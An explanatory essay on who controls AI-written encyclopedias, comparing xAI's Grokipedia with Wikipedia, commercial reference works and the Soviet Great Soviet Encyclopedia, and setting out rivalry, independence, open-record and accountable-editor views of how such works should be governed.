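# Governing AI encyclopedias: lessons from state, commercial and volunteer reference works

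## How encyclopedias are controlled, and how Grokipedia is made

People mostly use encyclopedias to look up things they don't already know, so they may not notice an error or a slant. That makes it important who controls the text. Governments have run encyclopedias, firms have sold them, and since 2001 volunteers have written Wikipedia, the largest one in the world. On 27 October 2025 the American company xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, launched Grokipedia. Like a commercial encyclopedia, it belongs to a company, but xAI's AI model, Grok, replaces the human writers and editors. Grok writes the articles or adapts them from Wikipedia, and then revises them.

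Musk presented Grokipedia as a remedy for bias. He had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and he promised that Grokipedia would aim for "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), the first full-scale comparison of the two encyclopedias, recounts both statements.

### Five editorial powers

Editorial control is the power to decide what an encyclopedia says, who writes it and what changes later. It includes the powers to appoint editors, choose sources, approve text, revise published text and keep the record of revisions. Different people can hold these powers.

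Whoever appoints the editors can shape a work without touching an article, by picking people (or a model) with suitable views. Whoever controls the sources can do much the same, since even an honest writer who may cite only government newspapers will tend to produce a government account. Whoever approves the text has the final check before publication. Revising published text was slow and expensive in print, because it took a new edition or a supplement, and the old volumes stayed on library shelves. On a website, the owner can change an article for every reader at once, and the old text disappears unless somebody has kept a copy. A record of revisions therefore matters much more online than it did on paper, because without one an outsider who suspects a change has little evidence of it.

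A safeguard, in this setting, is any rule, body or record that limits how someone can use these powers, or that exposes their misuse.

The table shows who usually holds each power. The editors of a state-controlled encyclopedia answer to a government or ruling party, which often appoints them. A firm publishes a commercial encyclopedia for profit, using writers it hires or commissions. The columns for these two types describe typical cases, and individual works differ.

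| Power | State-controlled encyclopedia | Commercial encyclopedia | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing editors | Government or ruling party | The publishing firm | Nobody: almost anyone may edit, and volunteers choose administrators | xAI, which builds and instructs Grok |
| Choosing sources | Editors, within official limits | Commissioned writers and the firm's editors | Volunteers, under rules they wrote | Grok |
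| Approving text | Chief editors, often with officials above them | The firm's editors | Nobody in advance, for most articles | Grok |
| Revising published text | Editors, sometimes on state orders | The firm | Almost any volunteer | Grok, on readers' proposals or its own |
| Keeping the record of revisions | The state publisher, usually in private | The firm, usually in private | The Wikimedia Foundation's servers, open to the public | xAI, through a public edit log |

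In Wikipedia's column, unlike the others, hardly any of the powers has a single holder. Contributors change articles directly and can undo one another's changes, as *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) describes. Earlier versions stay visible. A non-profit, the Wikimedia Foundation, runs the servers. Whether a determined minority can still take over such a system depends on rules that the table leaves out.

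Every cell in Grokipedia's column leads back to one company. The Wikipedian's *The World According to Grok*, a post on a blog about Wikipedia, says that Musk sets the terms for everything. In the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, spoke of a "vertically integrated, centrally controlled knowledge production system". The same article adds that nobody outside the company knows how far Musk can affect Grok's individual decisions. Showing that he interferes day to day would take evidence beyond ownership of the whole chain.

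A state-controlled encyclopedia also concentrates power, but human editors carry out the state's orders, and they can delay, argue, leak or resign. As far as xAI has disclosed, Grokipedia has no such editors between the owner's instructions and the finished article.

### What Grok is

Grok is a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by predicting one small piece of text at a time. According to Hadad and colleagues, it recombines patterns from human writing and does not rely on an explicit representation of the world. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator gives the model before every task, such as which sources to trust or what tone to take.

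An AI encyclopedia is one whose articles are written and revised mainly by a language model. Its operator can change how it covers a subject by rewording the system prompt, and the new instructions apply to every article the model writes or revises from then on. A chief editor who wanted the same change would have to persuade or replace writers. The operator can also change coverage through training, which is slower and harder for outsiders to see.

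The instructions xAI gives Grok for writing Grokipedia are mostly unknown. The company has not disclosed how it builds the encyclopedia, according to *LLMpedia* (2026), which examined published articles in February 2026. One article accidentally included fragments of the model's internal exchanges with its search tools. This is good evidence that Grok looks things up while it writes rather than relying only on its training. *LLMpedia* also found articles that merged different people. One combined a politician with a basketball player, and another combined three people. *LLMpedia* treats these errors as further signs of retrieval, but they seem to be weaker evidence, since a model writing from memory can also confuse people with the same name.

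### From Wikipedia page to Grokipedia article

Musk outlined the procedure at a conference in September 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He said Grok looks at a source such as a Wikipedia page, determines "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and then rewrites the page to remove falsehoods, correct half-truths and add context. A few days after the launch, he said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", according to *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, an article by Tuquero (2025) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

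Wikipedia's licence allows this. Anyone may copy and alter the text, even for profit, so long as they credit the source and release the result on the same terms. Triedman and Mantzarlis used that credit line to sort the articles. They copied nearly the whole site between 28 and 30 October 2025, and found a notice of adaptation from Wikipedia on 496,058 articles, or 56 percent. The other 385,139 had no such notice, and xAI's own terms govern their reuse. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, an arm of the Wikimedia Foundation, though the study was independent of both, and the pair published their data and code.)

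Triedman and Mantzarlis measured how much the two groups of articles differed from their Wikipedia originals. They split each article into short passages, represented each passage's meaning as a list of numbers, and scored its similarity to the closest match on Wikipedia. A score of 1 would mean no measurable difference. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90, and those without it averaged 0.77. Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect that xAI used different prompts for the two groups.

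The notice is still only a rough guide to whether an article was copied from Wikipedia. Some articles without it reproduce Wikipedia word for word. The entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India even repeats a grammatical error from the original, "Commissioned on 1996". Articles with the notice are not always pure copies, since they come with a public log of the changes Grok made to the Wikipedia text. Articles without the notice have no such log. The innocent explanation is that Grok wrote many of them from scratch and had no changes to list. But this means readers will find Grok's departures from Wikipedia hardest to trace in the articles that differ from it most.

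Popular Wikipedia pages were much more likely to have a Grokipedia counterpart at launch. Grokipedia had about 12 percent as many articles as the English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia pages drew roughly 69 percent of the English Wikipedia's page views that month. Hadad and colleagues modelled the selection statistically, using each page's views, references, recent edits and recent reverts (edits that undo someone else's). With the other factors held constant, they estimated that a page in the lowest band of popularity had a 0.5 percent chance of appearing in Grokipedia, compared with 83 percent for a page in the highest band.

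Rewriting followed a different pattern from inclusion. Among the included pages, Grok more often left very popular ones unchanged and more often rewrote those with many references and many recent reverts. Hadad and colleagues counted a page as unchanged whenever it carried the Wikipedia notice, so "unchanged" here means "close to the original". The finding still matters for control because Grok tended to write new text where Wikipedia's volunteers had been arguing, and readers of the new article see one settled version without the argument behind it.

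Grok also picks the sources as it writes and revises, *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes, so no separate person or committee decides what counts as evidence. Wikipedia's volunteers keep a public list of about 880 web domains whose reliability they have debated. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 57 of the 100 websites each encyclopedia cites most often are the same. But Grokipedia's top 100 includes 19 academic sites, compared with Wikipedia's two, and 29 mainstream news outlets, compared with 40. Grokipedia also relies more on social networks and other sites with user-generated content.

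Finished articles often carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok", as quoted in Al Jazeera's reprint of Tuquero's article, *What's Grokipedia, Musk's AI-powered rival to Wikipedia?* (2025). At newspapers and publishing houses, the fact-checker is normally someone other than the writer. According to the label, the model that wrote the article also checked it, and no person is named as responsible for mistakes. Mantzarlis told CJR that Grok on its own was not obviously something he would trust with any kind of fact-checking.

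### How an article changes

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia themselves. To request a correction, they log in, select a passage and describe the change in a form. The suggestion then appears in the article's edit log, a public list of proposed and completed changes with the decision on each. DiResta and Robertson (2026) describe the review process in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*. A suggestion starts as "in review", then Grok marks it "approved" or "rejected" and explains why. An approved suggestion becomes "implemented" once the text has changed. In the first months after the launch, half of all suggestions got a decision within about three minutes, much faster than most human editors could manage.

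People used the form from the first day, although access may have been uneven. Hadad and colleagues collected 13,116 proposals from 4,506 people, covering 4,730 pages, between 27 October and 24 November 2025. Only 104 of the proposals fell between 4 and 13 November. They suggest that either xAI had limited the form to some users for a while or the system registered proposals from those days late.

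Grok also proposes changes to its own articles and decides whether to accept them. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, analysed the edit logs for CJR's article and found that these proposals rose sharply in December 2025 and came to make up more than three-quarters of all suggestions. Many seemed to come from daily news or trending topics on X, the social network that xAI also owns. In one case, Grok proposed noting in the article on US representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the proposal because it concerned a minor personal conflict of passing interest.

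Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions, compared with 70 percent of those from humans. So it does not approve its own suggestions automatically, and some of the rejections look like sensible editing. But the review is not independent, because the same model does it under the same owner's instructions. Any bias that the training or the system prompt has introduced into a suggestion is likely to affect the decision to accept it too.

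### Versions, size and ownership

- **27 October 2025.** xAI launches version 0.1 with 885,279 articles.
- **21 November 2025.** Version 0.2 follows. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a study of 1,394 pairs of articles, found version 0.1 much wordier than this one.
- **2 February 2026.** SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, buys xAI.
- **14 March 2026.** Grok appears to rewrite a large part of the encyclopedia in one go, judging by DiResta and Robertson's comparison of old and new edit logs.
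- **August 2026.** Grokipedia's landing page gives a total of more than 6 million articles, at a time when updates have been at a standstill since April. The English Wikipedia had just over 7 million in September 2025.
- **30 September 2026.** Version 0.3 arrives, shortly after editing resumes. The old home page had little on it besides a logo and a search box. The new one adds featured articles, popular articles and a panel of recent edits, and a separate page of live edits shows more changes at once, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026).
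- **October 2026.** The company, which had already become SpaceXAI in July, takes the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Most research on Grokipedia predates both changes and calls it xAI.

Version 0.3 was still the latest at the start of December 2026.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* points out that all earlier studies used version 0.1, the text of the launch period. Triedman and Mantzarlis, for example, found that in October 2025 the typical article without a Wikipedia notice had an outline 4.6 times as long as its Wikipedia counterpart's. Since then xAI has shortened the articles, rewritten many of them and added some 5 million more, so a figure from the first week may no longer describe the current articles.

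## Four views on what an AI encyclopedia needs

Musk and his harshest critics agree that an encyclopedia can be biased and that the bias matters, but they disagree about the remedy. On the rivalry view, the best safeguard is a competing encyclopedia, which one company may run as it sees fit. On the independence view, no safeguard works while the owner has the final say. On the open-record view, the test is whether outsiders can see, dispute and reverse every change. On the accountable-editor view, named and qualified people must review the text and take responsibility for it, whether a person or an AI drafted it.

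The same person can hold more than one of these views. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia in 2001 and later became one of its best-known critics, has argued for two of them.

### The rivalry view

In late September 2025 the investor David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Wikipedia was "hopelessly biased". He complained that left-wing activists maintained the biographies and fought off reasonable corrections. He thought the problem was worse because Google often lists Wikipedia first and AI companies trust it as training material. Musk responded by announcing Grokipedia, which he called a "massive improvement over Wikipedia" and a necessary step towards understanding the universe, according to The New York Sun's *Elon Musk Announces AI-Powered ‘Grokipedia’ To Challenge Left-Leaning Wikipedia*. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Takes On Wikipedia With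 AI-Powered Grokipedia Launch* reports that he later credited Sacks with the idea.

Musk and Sacks made their case in posts and interviews. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Wikipedia's editors, and its rules about sources, lean to the left.
2. Critics cannot fix this from inside, because the same editors judge every correction.
3. Wikipedia has no serious competitor and feeds both search results and AI models, so its slant spreads well beyond its own pages.
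4. A model can apply one standard to millions of articles, with no personal stake in any of them.
5. Readers can compare the results and choose, so nobody outside the company needs to control how it runs the rival.

The claim about source rules has more support than Wikipedia's defenders sometimes admit. In Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026), Sanger says that very few of the sources Wikipedia heavily restricts are left-wing, and the magazine agrees that editors have marked far more right-wing outlets as questionable. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, accepts the imbalance but attributes it to the quality of conservative media, and suggests that right-wing billionaires pay for something better. Settling the founders' disagreement about the cause would require comparing how accurate the outlets are.

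As for the single standard, Musk has said that automation will do away with "agenda-driven editing". The Wikipedian, no admirer of the project, concedes that a model will treat a topic more consistently across many pages than people will, and that it won't burn out or hold grudges. But consistency doesn't ensure fairness, because a bad standard would affect all six million articles it was applied to.

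Supporters of a rival to Wikipedia also complain, fairly, that readers lack choice. Quillette's *AI and the Wiki Wars* (2026) calls Wikipedia a "knowledge monopoly" and lists earlier challengers that most readers won't have heard of, including Citizendium, Conservapedia, Everipedia and Justapedia. The Wikipedian considers Wikipedia risk-averse and suggests that a visible alternative could be good for it. It adds that serving people who feel excluded elsewhere is just how a market works.

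One objection to the worry about AI training comes from White (2025), a technology writer and critic of Sacks, who pointed out that AI companies don't have to train their models on Wikipedia and can stop if they dislike the content. Musk could reply that this is a reason to build Grokipedia, since companies that want to stop need something else to use. It is less clear whether they may use Grokipedia. NTD's *Musk Announces Grokipedia Amid Growing Concerns of Bias on Wikipedia* reports that before the launch he promised an "open source knowledge repository" that the public could use without limits. However, xAI's own terms cover the articles that Grok did not adapt from Wikipedia.

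### Sanger's competing articles

Sanger also wants competition, but within Wikipedia. In *Enable competing articles*, he argues that the site's editors share an outlook he calls GASP: globalist, academic, secular and progressive. The essay is one of nine reform proposals he posted the day before Musk announced Grokipedia.

Sanger's better examples concern selection more than error. An Indian acquaintance told him that the article on Chennai was good in many respects but treated the arrival of the British East India Company as the city's beginning, passing over centuries of Tamil history. Every sentence in such an article might be accurate, but the writers' choice of what to include slants it. Sanger argues that writers from another tradition would choose differently even if they were scrupulously neutral.

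So he proposes that anyone unhappy with an article may start a second one on the same topic. The newcomer's article begins in a hidden drafting area and becomes public when it passes some objective tests. Sanger suggests several without insisting on any of them:

- It differs from existing articles by at least 25 percent.
- It is at least a third as long as the main article, or 2,000 words, whichever is shorter.
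- It has at least two sources and three substantial contributors.
- A varied group of human raters scores it highly enough, or an agreed AI system approves it.

Each article would have a declared "framework" that specifies its intended audience and intellectual tradition, its acceptable sources, and the range of opinion considered respectable. Sanger sketches frameworks for Catholicism, French thought, American schools and strict neutrality, among others. Existing Wikipedia editors could carry on as before under a "status quo framework". Writers in every framework would still have to attribute disputed claims to the people who hold them. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, the panel that settles serious disputes between editors, would enforce each framework's rules. Reader ratings would determine which article appears first, and an open-source language model would choose until there were enough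 ratings.

Tim Shell, a business partner of Wales, had a similar idea for Nupedia, Wikipedia's predecessor. He wanted several articles on each topic. Sanger, then editor-in-chief, opposed him, and Wales sided with Sanger because the project had too few writers to spare any for duplicates. Sanger now thinks that reason no longer applies.

The proposal's most interesting promise is to limit the effect of corruption. Someone who pays to slant an article, or a group that takes over a page, would control only that version, and readers could still find the others. But the design repeats the problem of ownership on a smaller scale, because the first author of an article decides who may work on it and needn't explain. Sanger's sample "modern Chinese framework" accepts official state publications as sources, so readers would get something close to the state's account, with a label on it. He would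 presumably reply that this is the purpose of the label, and that an honest label is better than a hidden slant. And since most people read the first result, whoever runs the ratings would gain much of the power.

Wikipedia has not adopted the plan. According to Techdirt, a technology blog, Sanger tried in 2026 to revive a version of his proposals as a project within Wikipedia and was banned for the way he recruited supporters rather than for the ideas.

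Sanger is only a partial ally of Musk. In *Grokipedia*, Sanger welcomed the launch, gave the article about himself a C, and urged Wikipedians to reform now that they had competition. He also had ChatGPT rate the neutrality of introductions on 11 contentious topics, and it rated Grokipedia's more neutral on average. He called the exercise unscientific, and he had originally chosen the topics to show Wikipedia's bias. He advised readers to consult both encyclopedias and trust neither one's claim to neutrality. He relies on competition to put pressure on publishers but doesn't claim that this pressure alone will keep Musk honest.

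### The independence view

Ryan McGrady, who edits Wikipedia and studies internet platforms, published the fullest statement of this view a week after Grokipedia's launch. *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* (McGrady, 2025) starts from the observation that nearly every encyclopedia claims to be neutral. Encyclopedias differ in what they mean by "neutral" and in who decides that meaning.

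Wikipedia's volunteers define neutrality as a faithful summary of the best available sources, with each view given space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. This shifts their arguments from what is true to which sources to use. They prefer sources that have a reputation for checking facts and issuing corrections, and that have no stake in the subject. In McGrady's example, a writer who is glad that unicorns don't exist and a writer who is sorry can both be reliable, and editors should prefer either to a writer who thinks unicorns are real. But he thinks Wikipedia's public list of much-debated sources has encouraged editors to classify whole outlets when they should argue case by case.

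His argument about Grokipedia goes as follows:

1. No definition of neutrality applies itself. Somebody must decide which sources count and how much room each opinion gets.
2. Whoever can overrule everybody else makes that decision in the end.
3. On Grokipedia, that person is Musk.
4. The makers of older encyclopedias also needed the consent of powerful people, and that consent limited what they could publish.
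5. Wikipedia has no such owner, so an encyclopedia can manage without one.

McGrady identifies a problem but does not propose a solution. If the problem is that the owner has the final say, a natural solution is to separate ownership from editorial control.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. McGrady writes that the training data, the weighting of sources and the balancing of viewpoints hardly matter if the final step is a filter or adjustment that reflects Musk's wishes. He cites New York Times reporting that Musk has involved himself in Grok's development and nudged it to the right on several issues. Outsiders can't confirm that such a step exists, but the argument may hold without one. Employees who know what the owner thinks can write instructions he will like without being told to, and the result would look the same to readers.

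McGrady also asked Grok how Grokipedia ranks its sources. Grok answered with a table that ranked official records and posts by verified X users as high as peer-reviewed research, or higher, on many topics. It gave the Kremlin's website as an example of a direct source for historical events. McGrady doubts that Grok can reliably describe its own workings, but takes the table as a sign of how the developers want people to see the project. The LSE Impact Blog (2025), run by the London School of Economics, criticizes the preference for verified users more harshly, arguing that authority goes "to the highest bidder" because a blue check on X costs £8 a month.

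The history in McGrady's essay goes back to Pliny the Elder, who compiled his *Natural History* in first-century Rome and had ties to the emperors Vespasian and Titus. McGrady says encyclopedists needed patrons because huge books were expensive to produce and copy, and because rulers tightly controlled sources of knowledge. Volunteers with cheap web servers avoided that expense. An encyclopedia written by an advanced language model may bring it back, at least while good models are very expensive to build.

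A recent dispute shows how Wikipedia works without an owner. In November 2025 Wales told CNN that its article on the Gaza genocide was one of the worst he had seen in a long time, having already proposed different wording on the article's discussion page. Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, reports that volunteers were furious, and that one told him to show his homework and argue his position, because he "is just an editor". Musk would probably not face a similar challenge from Grok.

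But Sacks could cite the episode too. If even a founder can't change an article he considers badly biased, perhaps the editors who wrote it have become the owners. Removing the proprietor doesn't settle who takes his place. Independence can only mean that those who pay for the encyclopedia don't decide its content. It can't mean that nobody holds any power, since the Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia's servers.

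McGrady also answers the rivalry view. He asks what happens when other chief executives dislike their coverage and start their own encyclopedias, and he imagines one from McDonald's and another from British Petroleum. Readers would have more encyclopedias to choose from, but each would give its owner's account of itself.

### The open-record view

Taha Yasseri, a professor of technology and society at Trinity College Dublin, readily agreed with Musk that Wikipedia is biased. His essay *Grokipedia* (Yasseri, 2025) appeared eleven days before the encyclopedia launched. Wikipedia's volunteers may only report what others have published, so they pass on the biases of the press and universities. Between 80 and 90 percent of the English edition's editors identify as men, and people who volunteer tend to resemble one another in motives, values and often politics.

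Yasseri then applies the same reasoning to AI. Language models learn from the internet, including Wikipedia, and they reproduce what they find there. He cites a study that put 2,500 political questions to four leading models. Grok was the most neutral of them, and it still leaned left. If neither volunteers nor models can be free of bias, the sensible thing to ask is whether anyone can see the bias and do something about it. Yasseri and his co-author Saeedeh Mohammadi share this view with the Wikimedia Foundation and with Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson, who audited Grokipedia's edit logs. Its premises are these:

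1. Every encyclopedia takes on the biases of its sources and of whoever writes it, and a change of writer doesn't remove them.
2. People can allow for a bias, or argue against it, once they can see it.
3. To see it they need the earlier versions, the disagreements and the reasons for each decision.
4. Seeing it isn't enough. Outsiders must be able to challenge a decision under written rules and take the dispute to somebody who didn't make it.

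Yasseri warns that AI writing can create an "illusion of consensus". A model produces likely, fluent sentences, and readers may not realise that experts disagree. Wikipedia shows disagreement in edit histories, discussion pages and warnings on disputed claims. The concern fits the earlier finding that Grok tended to write new text for pages where volunteers had been undoing one another's edits.

Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation told PolitiFact that Wikipedia's processes are open to public review, whereas Grokipedia relies on rapid AI-generated content "with limited transparency and oversight". Grokipedia's edit log provides some transparency, but not independent review.

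In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta recalls that the original Grokipedia article about her falsely said her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She reported the errors to the chatbot, and the corrections came about two weeks later. She objects to having had nobody to argue with, rather than to the delay. Wikipedia's volunteers can also be slow, but there she could have put her evidence on a discussion page, talked to human editors and appealed. On Grokipedia, she writes, it wasn't clear that the bot was listening.

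These views still leave room for AI. DiResta praises Community Notes, the system on X that attaches corrections to misleading posts. Language models can write the notes, and she thinks they do it well, but a note appears only when users with different perspectives agree that it should. Yasseri would go further and let people discuss the notes as well as rate them. Research he took part in found that discussion modelled on Wikipedia's made participants more accurate and more trusting, even when some of it was between people and AI. Community Notes suggests that a private company can share control of a text, but the company built the system before Musk bought X, and he could presumably close it.

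A record only helps if somebody reads it. Grokipedia stopped processing edits in April 2026, and Techdirt reported that almost nobody noticed (*Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed*, 2026). Wikipedia's open arguments let a minority prove that it lost, but Sanger would say that they don't help much if the same side wins every time.

### The accountable-editor view

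Before 2001 this view hardly needed a name, because having experts write the articles was how people made encyclopedias. Sanger gives the traditional defence in his essay on Grokipedia. He says specialist reference works and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* are generally reliable because experts write the articles and others then copyedit and fact-check them. Publishers have followed this slow and expensive process for a couple of centuries. Sanger tried to bring some of it online with Citizendium, which Edge (2007) describes as adding "gentle expert oversight" to Wikipedia's model and requiring contributors to use their real names.

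Applied to an AI encyclopedia, the case has four steps:

1. Most readers can't judge an article for themselves, so somebody competent must do it first.
2. That person should have something to lose if the article is wrong. A named expert has a reputation and perhaps a job. Grok has neither.
3. AI is good at finding material, but poor at deciding what matters.
4. So AI can do the research, and people should decide what to publish and answer for it.

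The third step comes from Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports that he looked himself up and found two articles. One had merged him with a baseball player and coach of the same name who died in 2002. The other was about him, but it ran to 5,600 words, explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and contained 32 errors. Only seven of the errors looked to him like pure invention.

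Adair still sees a place for AI in encyclopedias, because he also reread his Wikipedia article. At 700 words it was concise and free of errors, but it gave too much space to trivial events and too little to larger ones, and it included no criticism of his work. Grok had found details and context that the volunteers had missed. Adair thinks AI is fairly good at searching obscure parts of the internet and can add balance to articles that lack it. He suggests that Wikipedia's overworked editors could use AI to find material while continuing to judge it themselves.

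Sanger also found that Grokipedia had richer detail because Grok could draw on more kinds of sources, and McGrady called its use of primary and self-published material potentially its most instructive experiment. But a writer in Prospect found that 23 of the 98 citations in the Grokipedia article about him led to his own website, compared with three of 29 on Wikipedia. An author's website is a good source for when his books came out but not for whether they are any good, so somebody has to judge what each source can be trusted for.

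Wikipedia already works partly in the way Adair recommends. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* explains that a tool called ORES flags suspicious edits and human editors decide what to do about them. The Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy includes helping editors find information faster, according to The Decoder. But on 20 March 2026 the English Wikipedia adopted a rule against using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", as quoted by Digitalis, a consultancy. The rule passed by 40 votes to 2, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. The wording, as quoted, does not rule out using AI for research.

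Wales defends the human part of this arrangement. In February 2026, Gizmodo reported him saying that he goes to Wikipedia for "human-vetted knowledge". *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June he still ruled out a direct role for AI in editing because its fabrications, though fewer than before, remained "very, very bad". But Wikipedia satisfies only half of the accountable-editor view, because although people review the text, many use pseudonyms and nobody checks their qualifications.

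The view rests on two claims about AI. The first, that models write badly and confuse people, may weaken because models are improving fast. Sanger expected xAI to fix the repetition easily. The second claim, about responsibility, doesn't depend on the quality of the models' work. Even if Grok made fewer mistakes than a professor, a person it had libelled would want somebody to answer for it.

The bigger difficulty is the number of articles. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each, which is quick for a complex subject, reading six million articles once would take three million hours, or a year's work for about 1,500 people. Checking updates would take more. Sanger has suggested reducing the work by having the model flag low-confidence claims for people who know the subject to check, though this would miss any errors the model didn't flag.

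### Where the views fit together

Three of the four views are compatible with a company owning an AI encyclopedia, with or without conditions. Supporters of the fourth, the independence view, object to the owner having the final say, but not to the owner funding it.

| View | May a company own it? | May AI write it? | What Grokipedia lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Yes, and run it freely | Yes | Nothing, provided that readers can choose |
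| Independence | Yes, if others have the last word | Yes, if the owner does not instruct it | Anyone who can overrule Musk |
| Open-record | Yes, if outsiders can get changes reversed | Yes | A judge of disputes other than Grok |
| Accountable-editor | Yes, if named editors answer for the text | It may draft, but people approve | A responsible person |

Several reference works already combine these approaches. Wikipedia is independent of an owner and open to inspection. *Britannica* has long combined a commercial publisher with expert contributors. Citizendium asked for real names and expert oversight while letting the public contribute. Sanger's competing articles would add rivalry to Wikipedia's public record. The two would work well together because readers can choose between encyclopedias more sensibly if they can see how each one reaches its decisions.

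Someone who believes in competition can welcome all the other safeguards as things a publisher might offer to attract readers, but would object to requiring them. This is a real disagreement with McGrady, because a company that may withdraw a safeguard whenever it likes still makes the final decision.

Openness and expertise also conflict, though to a lesser degree. Suppose an anonymous reader with a good source contradicts a named professor. Under the open-record view, the source should settle the dispute, whoever cited it, while under the accountable-editor view, the professor decides and takes the blame if she is wrong. An encyclopedia can have both a public log and named editors, but it needs a rule for such disputes.

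### The factual questions that divide them

Much of the rest turns on facts, and the history of older encyclopedias bears on most of them.

1. Can editors resist the people who appoint them? If they often can, naming responsible editors protects readers even when an owner picks them. If they usually give way, somebody has to secure their independence first.
2. Does openness prevent capture, meaning lasting control by a small group or an outside power? Yasseri and DiResta rely on open argument to correct a slanted article. Sacks and Sanger think one faction has already won on Wikipedia, in full view of everyone.
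3. Do the owner's views shape the text? McGrady expects them to, while Musk says automation removes the agenda. A general lean to the right would not settle it. The telling evidence would be articles that favour Musk, his companies and his particular opinions.
4. Can outsiders detect changes and get errors corrected? The open-record view needs both. A log that the company can stop updating, or alter, would be much weaker than one that outsiders copy and keep.
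5. Does competition work? Readers would have to notice differences in quality and act on them, and the publisher would have to care. An owner rich enough to run an encyclopedia at a loss may not.
6. Can anyone outside a company bind it, through a board, a contract or the law? If so, a private owner could give up the last word in a way that lasts. If not, McGrady's remedy would require a different owner or none, and readers of a company's encyclopedia would have to depend on its goodwill and on their freedom to leave.

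## Can editors resist a state that orders revisions?

The *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* is among the hardest historical tests of whether editors can resist the people who appoint them. Its three editions came out between 1926 and 1978, under a government that owned the publishing house, paid the contributors and, in the 1930s, had some of the editors shot. Famous scientists sat on its boards and thousands of specialists wrote for it, so if expertise and reputation alone could protect a text, this encyclopedia should show some sign of it.

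### The first edition and the purges

The encyclopedia's editors started with more freedom than its later reputation suggests. According to Vladimirsky's *Knowledge Is Power* (2019), the first edition included some non-Marxist political views and employed many scholars who had made their careers before the 1917 revolution. Its founders still wanted it to present a single view of the world, whereas older encyclopedias had included contradictory opinions. Vladimirsky, citing work including the historian Brian Kassof's study of this edition, writes that it had to outdo the Bible as a guide to daily life.

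The party controlled appointments from the beginning. Department editors had to be party members, and several committees had to approve every new appointment. Party bodies also recommended extra entries at short notice, and the editors could hardly tell a senior official that his article was too long. When an entry was about a contributor, the editors asked him to check and correct it.

The state also had financial leverage. Libraries, universities and government offices had to subscribe, so the publisher did not need to please readers. Contributors earned 240 roubles for a printed sheet, roughly a twenty-sixth of a volume, when a skilled worker made about 40 roubles a month. Few writers would have wanted to lose such well-paid work over a disputed paragraph.

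The purges then reached the encyclopedia's editors. The first volume named Otto Schmidt, a mathematician and later a polar explorer, as head of a board of 14 veteran revolutionaries. By 1938, according to the American magazine Time, he was the only one left. The government had imprisoned the journalist Karl Radek and shot Nikolai Bukharin, once among the most powerful men in the party. Vladimirsky counts a different group, the first volume's twelve department editors, and finds that ten "were repressed or died". That wording includes natural deaths, so it doesn't give a death toll for the purges. Every volume printed an updated list of editors, so readers could compare the lists to see who had fallen from favour.

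In June 1937, with the arrests under way, Schmidt wrote to the Politburo, the party's top committee. He asked for a second edition as soon as possible, because so many biographies and articles on policy needed rewriting. He also proposed that the editorial board have exclusive powers of censorship, and that the publisher adopt a special binding so that politically incorrect pages would be easy to replace. The censorship powers might have given the editors some protection from outside censors, but the binding would have helped the state revise the past more quickly. The letter doesn't show whether Schmidt believed in this kind of revision or simply hoped to survive.

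Bukharin's biography shows the problem that Schmidt was trying to solve. A scan listed in Wikimedia Commons' *Category:Great Soviet Encyclopedia* places the original article in columns 271 to 284 of volume 8, from 1927, when Bukharin was still in the Politburo. He was convicted of treason in 1938, nine years before the edition was finished. The encyclopedia changed its description of him several times as the party line moved, but each change required printing new pages, and people who had bought the 1927 volume still had the original article.

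### A decree and a chain of signatures

In February 1949 the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, published a decree on the second edition of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia. The Council ordered the editors to "show the superiority of socialist culture over the culture of the capitalist world" and to criticise "bourgeois" tendencies in science and technology from the party's standpoint. It also listed the first edition's faults, including poor planning, neglect of important Soviet events and incorrect accounts of certain political figures.

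William Benton, the owner of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, interviewed the editors in Moscow in 1955. They told him frankly that every article reflected their Marxist-Leninist outlook, according to American Heritage's *A Soviet View Of Six Great Americans*. Benton wrote in *This Is the Challenge* that the Council of Ministers chose the board, which answered only to the Council.

Benton was far from neutral. He had been a US senator and organised his government's foreign broadcasting, and he wanted Americans to take Soviet education more seriously as a threat. When the book was nearly ready, his assistant John Howe (1958) asked the director of the CIA for permission to print the director's praise on the jacket. But the decree was public and the editors described their outlook openly, so the main facts don't depend on Benton's judgement.

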